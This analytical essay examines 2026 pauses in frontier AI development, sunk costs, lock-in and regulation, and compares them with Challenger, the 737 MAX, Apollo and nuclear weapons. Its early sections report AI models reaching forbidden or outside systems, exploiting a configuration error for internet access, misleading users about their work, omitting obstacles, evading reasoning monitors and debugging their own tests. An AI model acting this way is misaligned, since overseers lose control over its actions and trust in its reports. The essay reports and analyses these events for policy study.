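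OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra. It also said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, but judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

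OpenAI reported that, in simulated tests designed after the Hugging Face incident, the previous model tried to reach forbidden systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. Its new monitoring also brought a lasting increase of about 20 per cent in the computing used by the work it covered.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards set out in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed that it had paused some of its own higher-risk training environments and halted outside cybersecurity tests. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff accidentally gave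 them internet access during testing. Anthropic still stopped part of its work after dropping its pledge, although this pause was narrower than the pledge had implied.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems. The agents found several, which OpenAI fixed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company resumed work on 1 October with internet access blocked and announced this about three weeks later.

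Outsiders could not confirm that 11 days had been enough. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

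### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI announced in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and could do more complex work alone, but in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried on without asking and used outside tools when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between respecting limits and persisting with hard tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause.

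The company hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the system that later training turns into a product. If that worked, much of the earlier work would keep its value, and abandoning the release would cost far less than abandoning the whole model. The company would still lose the later training and whatever the model would have earned.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version. In its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company rates the new model's behaviour as similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

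The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 was safer than GPT-6.1, the version OpenAI had rejected. But one of GPT-6.1's weaknesses was honesty about its own work, and on one measure of that honesty GPT-6.2 did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

### Past spending, competition and revenue

By August OpenAI had completed its largest training run ever, which produced Astra and used more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The money was sunk, but the model was valuable and mainly needed better safeguards. Releasing it could therefore be the better choice on future costs and benefits alone, provided that OpenAI had judged the remaining risk correctly.

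OpenAI explained the August pause and the release of Astra in two posts, and in neither did it cite past investment as a reason to continue. It came closest when it wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but there it was describing the drawbacks of slowing down, which it had chosen to accept.

Competition explains the quick return to work at least as well. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording. The companies had an interest in describing the problem this way, but many of the people closest to the work agreed with them.

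A pause could raise or lower expected revenue. OpenAI gave up an October release that might have attracted customers, but a model that misled them could also have driven them away. A pause may also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

The companies' internal documents would help to distinguish between these explanations, for example by showing whether managers weighed the sales lost in each extra week against the risk removed by waiting.

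### How strong is the lock-in?

The pauses are good evidence against strong lock-in, in which a company cannot bear the cost of stopping. OpenAI stopped important training twice in about two months and cancelled a release that was weeks away, while competing with Anthropic. Anthropic also paused some work while preparing to sell shares.

But these decisions tested only whether the companies could stop briefly. The training pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and none covered all of a company's work. OpenAI abandoned one version of a model, but kept the base model and soon released another version. Neither company had to give up a generation of models or break a large computing contract.

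A short pause may be long enough. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that developers should pause for as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed period. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had met those standards, and it was rewriting its safety rules at the time. It has also promised to slow or stop work on any system that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it makes that judgement itself.

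The cost of stopping may also rise. Most of Anthropic's new computing bills are due after 2026, so it made this year's decisions before it had to pay most of them. If a company continued a pause while such bills were coming due and after its rivals had released better models, that would be much stronger evidence that it was free to stop.

### The government's role

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI signed it during its September pause, so the accord cannot have caused the pause.

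Trump opposed slowing the industry down, as the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported on the same day. He had economic and political reasons. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and American officials fear that China would benefit if the United States stopped alone. Both reasons concern future losses, so neither requires an attachment to past spending.

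The government did not prevent companies from pausing voluntarily. OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked with officials there about the need to pace development. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its AI safety law by requiring companies to monitor models during training.

A joint pause would be legally harder than a pause by one company. American competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Felstead warns that a court might treat a formal agreement to stop developing models as automatically illegal. Under one proposed scheme, a developer would stop work if its model failed a test for dangerous abilities, then notify others so they could pause similar work. Notification, checks and penalties would make companies more likely to keep such an agreement, but also make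 it easier to prove that they had agreed to restrict competition.

Safety might not be an adequate defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competing on price would endanger the public. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, which Felstead considers easier to defend but still risky. A law requiring developers to stop when models reached specified danger levels would largely remove the problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass such a law, and Trump's position made it less likely.

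## How writers compare frontier AI with earlier programmes

Writers on AI often compare it with earlier technologies, but few discuss sunk costs or cancelled flagship projects directly. They mostly choose disasters, such as the Challenger flight, or programmes that reached their goal, such as Apollo and the atomic bomb. Most of the comparisons concern safety habits, rivalry and the downsides of a halt. The experiment that gave Staw's investment task to a language model is a rare direct use of sunk-cost research, but it tested how the model divided money, not whether an AI company could stop.

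### Three accidents and four mechanisms

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett and colleagues argue that an AI company could drift towards disaster even if everyone in it followed the safety rules. They take four mechanisms from research on organisations. Production pressure makes safety checks look like obstacles, until the people who want to wait have to prove there is a danger. Prior success gives false assurance, because people treat the absence of an accident as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy keeps information from those who could act on it. Independent oversight erodes when regulators come to trust the companies they regulate instead of checking them.

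They use two accidents besides Challenger. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open on 28 March 1979 and part of the reactor core melted. Staff had long handled small faults with informal fixes that they did not report or analyse systematically. During the accident, confusing and partly contradictory instrument readings led the operators to misunderstand what was happening inside the reactor.

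Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design, because modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing's engineers gave the software more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers who raised concerns.

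The 737 MAX is the closest of the three to the flagship projects because it involved path dependence. Pilots already knew the 737, which made another version easier to sell than a new aircraft. Boeing would have had that reason to modify the old design even if it had ignored its past spending.

This is how the four mechanisms are supposed to apply to AI:

| Mechanism | Earlier example | Claimed counterpart in AI |
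|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Boeing's race to answer a new Airbus | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance | Shuttle flights that survived damaged O-rings | Good test scores and releases without a visible disaster |
| Structural secrecy | Unreported faults at Three Mile Island | Safety researchers' concerns that do not reach the people who approve releases |
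| Erosion of oversight | Boeing staff doing the regulator's work | Companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Frontier AI matches the earlier programmes only in part. AI companies clearly face production pressure, as their employees' petition showed. But oversight of AI can hardly have eroded, because governments had not built much of it. The remedy therefore differs, since the FAA could take back work it had delegated, while AI regulators need skills they have never had. Barkett and colleagues also say that AI companies combine mechanisms that appeared singly in the older cases. Yet their own account of Challenger includes both production pressure and false assurance, and Boeing had both production pressure and weak oversight.

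They acknowledge other limits. Full evidence of normalisation exists only after a disaster, so for now they can show only that AI companies' behaviour is consistent with it. Safety researchers' departures and repeated changes to safety policies would also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. Engineers could inspect an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a fault. People in AI companies also know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing staff did at a similar stage.

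Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising risk. Researchers would collect successive versions of each company's safety policies and record what happened before each change. The changes should follow new safety information if the company is learning, but follow competitive events and loosen the rules if it is normalising risk.

Applied to the events of 2026, the test would give a mixed result. OpenAI tightened its security after its agents broke into outside companies' systems, which looks like learning. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a policy that depended on its rivals, which would count as normalisation under the test. But Anthropic discussed that trade-off in public, whereas the managers in Diane Vaughan's account of Challenger did not realise how much risk they were accepting. Someone applying the test may therefore mistake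 a deliberate decision to take a risk for a gradual failure to notice one.

### What disasters alone can't show

A critic could object that all three organisations were chosen for the comparison because they failed. To tell whether production pressure predicts disaster, we also need to know how common that pressure is among programmes that ended safely.

Suppose 5 per cent of programmes end in disaster, and 90 per cent of those were under heavy pressure. If 80 per cent of the safe programmes were also under heavy pressure, then a programme under heavy pressure has about a 5.6 per cent chance of disaster, barely above the overall rate. If only 20 per cent of the safe programmes were, the chance is about 19 per cent. We can't tell from three accident reports which share of safe programmes is closer to the truth.

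Barkett and colleagues reply that they chose the accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same mechanisms in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That finding makes it more likely that AI companies have them too, but it also weakens the warning, because most organisations in those industries have not had a catastrophe.

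Studying organisations that faced similar pressure and avoided accidents would help. The Columbia investigators did some of this by comparing NASA with the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes. Nobody can yet do the same for frontier AI, because there are few developers and none has a long record.

### The atomic bomb and late agreement

Matthew Rendall, who teaches politics at the University of Nottingham, draws on the history of nuclear weapons in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). Political scientists call it "securitisation" when people come to treat something as a threat that justifies extraordinary measures. Most work on securitisation concerned threats between states and similar groups until *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) reconsidered the scale at which threats were studied. Rendall uses "macrosecuritisation failure" to mean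 the failure to treat the bomb as a danger to everyone in time to stop countries from relying on it.

His argument is the Collingridge dilemma applied to nuclear weapons. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity as a whole. Many scientists and politicians wanted international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built their defences around nuclear weapons, and giving them up had become difficult.

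The second part explains why governments still don't act. Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but any war that happens could be far worse. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term and about 63 per cent over a century. Each government could reasonably expect to leave the problem to the next. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", because people alive now and soon after get most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the risk.

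Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, uses a general theory of cooperation to reach a similar view about timing. Countries find it hard to agree on rules for a new technology while its effects are uncertain. Agreement should become easier as they learn more, but by then lock-in limits what they can change.

The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that scientists in many countries knew in advance that the weapon might have enormous consequences, and worked to build it anyway. Ignorance therefore does not fully explain the early failure. Fear that an enemy will build a weapon first is a reason to continue even when everyone agrees about the danger. If AI developers have a similar fear of their rivals, better evidence of risk will not be enough to stop them.

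Governments have also partly reversed their reliance on nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal, and the world has far fewer warheads than at the peak in the 1980s. The major powers still keep theirs, mainly because their rivals do and little because of past spending. Nuclear weapons are therefore a better guide to competition between AI developers than to the effect of sunk costs.

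An opinion article published by Common Dreams argues that technologies disappear when people stop finding them useful, and that nuclear weapons could disappear for the same reason. Even if that is true of weapons, it is less relevant to AI, which millions of people want to use. A more relevant study is AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, which examines technologies that people have held back from using. It finds that strong social norms can sometimes restrain even a valuable technology, although the norms may be misguided.

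Rendall is cautious about extending his argument to AI. Many people expect the danger from AI to pass once researchers can make advanced systems reliably do what humans want, whereas the danger from nuclear weapons lasts as long as the weapons do. Rendall doubts the difference is so clear, because this research may be slow and incomplete, and a solution may not last. If he is right, developers could face a small risk with each new model and have a good commercial reason to accept it every time.

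### The halt after the Apollo 1 fire

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay on "moonshot safety", uses a fire at NASA to argue that a programme can stop even when it has a determined rival. On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a capsule fire during a launch-pad test. NASA halted Apollo for twenty months, redesigned the capsule and made it easier for staff to raise safety concerns. According to the essay, this helped Apollo succeed, while the Soviet Union kept going after its own failures and never reached the Moon.

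NASA stopped flying astronauts after the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967, but it launched three Apollo missions without crews between November 1967 and April 1968, including the first flights of its Moon rocket. After Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 in April 1967, the Soviet Union did not send up another cosmonaut for 18 months. Both countries paused for about the same time, so pausing can't explain why only the United States landed people on the Moon.

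The essay also claims that NASA skipped no step and never changed a milestone to suit the schedule. In 1968, however, the lunar module was late, and NASA sent Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon before any crew had tested the module. It did so partly because it worried that the Soviets would send people around the Moon first.

Apollo's recovery from the Apollo 1 fire shows that a programme with a rival and a deadline can survive a long interruption. But Congress kept paying NASA and its contractors while they redesigned the capsule, and no other American organisation could overtake NASA. An AI company lacks these advantages, and if it stopped for twenty months it might lose its customers and many of its staff to competitors.

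NASA also paused Apollo only after three people had died. It had previously flown astronauts in pure oxygen through the Mercury and Gemini programmes without a fire, which gave it the same false assurance as the Shuttle's safe returns. After Challenger, it grounded the Shuttle for longer than it had paused Apollo. NASA therefore responded to the two disasters in much the same way, although the essay presents Apollo as the example to follow and Challenger as the one to avoid.

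The essay's main evidence about AI is that Anthropic, under time pressure, used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to debug the software that would test that same model. Anthropic disclosed this and said it was monitoring the risk that a model might influence its own tests. The practice was questionable because the tests were meant to find out whether the model could be trusted. But a single case does not show normalisation, which is a gradual process.

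### Does investment make a halt harder each year?

Some advocates of a halt think that time is running out. They argue that stopping in 2023 would mainly have cost venture capitalists tens of billions of dollars, but that American growth, share prices and pensions have since come to depend on AI, and companies are borrowing more to build data centres. The later a halt came, they say, the deeper the recession it would cause, until no politician would risk one. Spending has grown quickly. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before.

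This argument concerns exit costs and does not assume that anyone is reluctant to write off past spending. It is easy to exaggerate by counting the same loss twice. If the government announced a halt, AI companies' shares would fall because investors expected lower profits. The decision rule already includes those lost profits in the value of continuing, so the fall in share prices is not a further cost of the same size.

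Debt can add a real cost to a halt. If AI companies could not repay their loans, their lenders might cut lending to businesses unrelated to AI. That risk would be smaller if the companies had paid for the same data centres out of profits. To judge how hard a halt has become, we need to know the total spent, who lent the money and how well the lenders could absorb a loss.

The cost also depends on what the government stops. Some advocates want to halt production of new AI chips while existing machines keep running. Chipmakers and builders would lose much of their business, but data-centre owners could keep serving customers, and their chips might hold their value longer because no faster ones would replace them. An order to switch off models already in use would cost much more.

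The cost of a halt need not rise every year. If investors lost confidence and share prices collapsed, a halt would cost less than before the crash because investors would already have taken many of the losses. People who fear for their jobs or wages may also support a halt even as it becomes more expensive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, includes lock-in among the social processes that could shape AI, but criticises some predictions of gradual disaster for leaving out organised opposition.

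Earlier cancellations offer little guidance. Congress stopped the supersonic airliner and the Texas collider after heavy spending, but neither project was large enough for its cancellation to cause a national recession. Jedlička thinks historical comparisons are useful mainly for revealing recurring patterns, and does not expect AI to follow any one precedent exactly.

### Private companies, customers and rivals

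Governments owned most of the flagship projects, whereas AI companies need investors willing to keep paying. Barnwell's private owners gave up when they could not fund the reprocessing plant alone. But private owners do not always quit promptly, and the Long Island Lighting Company stayed with Shoreham for decades. Investors also care mainly about profit, so they may keep funding a profitable product that endangers other people.

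AI companies also have customers and rapidly growing revenue, whereas Concorde had almost no buyers. This is a good reason to reject a simple comparison with Concorde, because a company with a popular product has reason to continue even without lock-in. The 737 MAX is more relevant, because strong sales can make it harder to stop for safety. Airlines had ordered thousands of the aircraft, so Boeing had a great deal to lose from delay.

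Computers used to train AI can be reused, which makes a pause in training cheaper and weakens the comparison with projects such as the Texas collider. Reuse helps much less if the danger comes from models that customers are already using, because making those models safe could mean leaving the computers idle.

The number of competitors is a more serious obstacle to a general halt. An opinion article in Quillette (2026) argues that a global ban on AI would be unenforceable because states, companies and individuals would carry on regardless. It points out that the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb within four years of the first American one. The comparison also supports a more hopeful reading, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than 80 years later. The article accepts that treaties can slow the spread of a technology. A delay of several years could be valuable if researchers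 used it to make AI safer.

Nuclear weapons need scarce materials that inspectors can track. AI software is much easier to copy, but the most advanced chips come from a small number of factories, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Rules on chips and data centres would therefore be easier to enforce than rules on research, although developers may find ways to build capable models with fewer chips.

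### Keeping options open

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to prepare to regulate AI without yet imposing strict limits on it. They think that within ten years AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but that nobody knows which benefits and dangers it will bring. Governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure ways to share information and write flexible laws, so if they wait until the dangers are obvious, it may be too late to respond well.

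Their proposals include confidential reports to government, independent audits and legal protection for employees who report serious risks. They estimate that one abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also favour rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears. They would let governments spend almost without limit on these measures, because the cost would be small compared with what is at stake.

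Winter and Bullock worry that regulation, like technology, can become locked in. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model underlying a leading model. Legislators would have needed a new law to change the threshold, so Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such definitions.

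They oppose a moratorium because they expect research to continue in authoritarian states and because AI might help prevent other catastrophes. They also thought in April 2026 that a moratorium had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some of their training, but President Trump's opposition to slowing the industry suggests that this judgement was sound.

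Waiting is less attractive if the cost of stopping is rising. Suppose a halt would cost 10 today and 30 in two years. A government that waits pays 30 only if it then finds it needs to stop, so waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of that is below one in three. If the cost stayed at 10, waiting would be cheaper unless a halt was certain to be needed. Any harm AI did during those two years would strengthen the case for acting now.

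Better information would have helped MPs to judge THORP. But officials' advice on Concorde did not help the Cabinet in 1970, because ministers held it back. Reporting rules are more likely to work if the information goes to several bodies, including some with no stake in the programme's survival.

None of this would release a company from its computing contracts. Developers could keep the option to leave by paying for break clauses like the one in Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX.

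Barkett and colleagues would go further than Winter and Bullock by requiring positive evidence of safety before a company released a model more widely. They would also give the power to stop a release to people who did not answer to the managers responsible for it. The Apollo essay proposes similar checks at each level of ability, with at least 60 working days for outside experts to test a model. Under these proposals a company would have to stop when the evidence was unclear, whereas it could continue under rules that wait for a specified danger to appear. This would give more protection against unforeseen dangers but would also delay some safe models.
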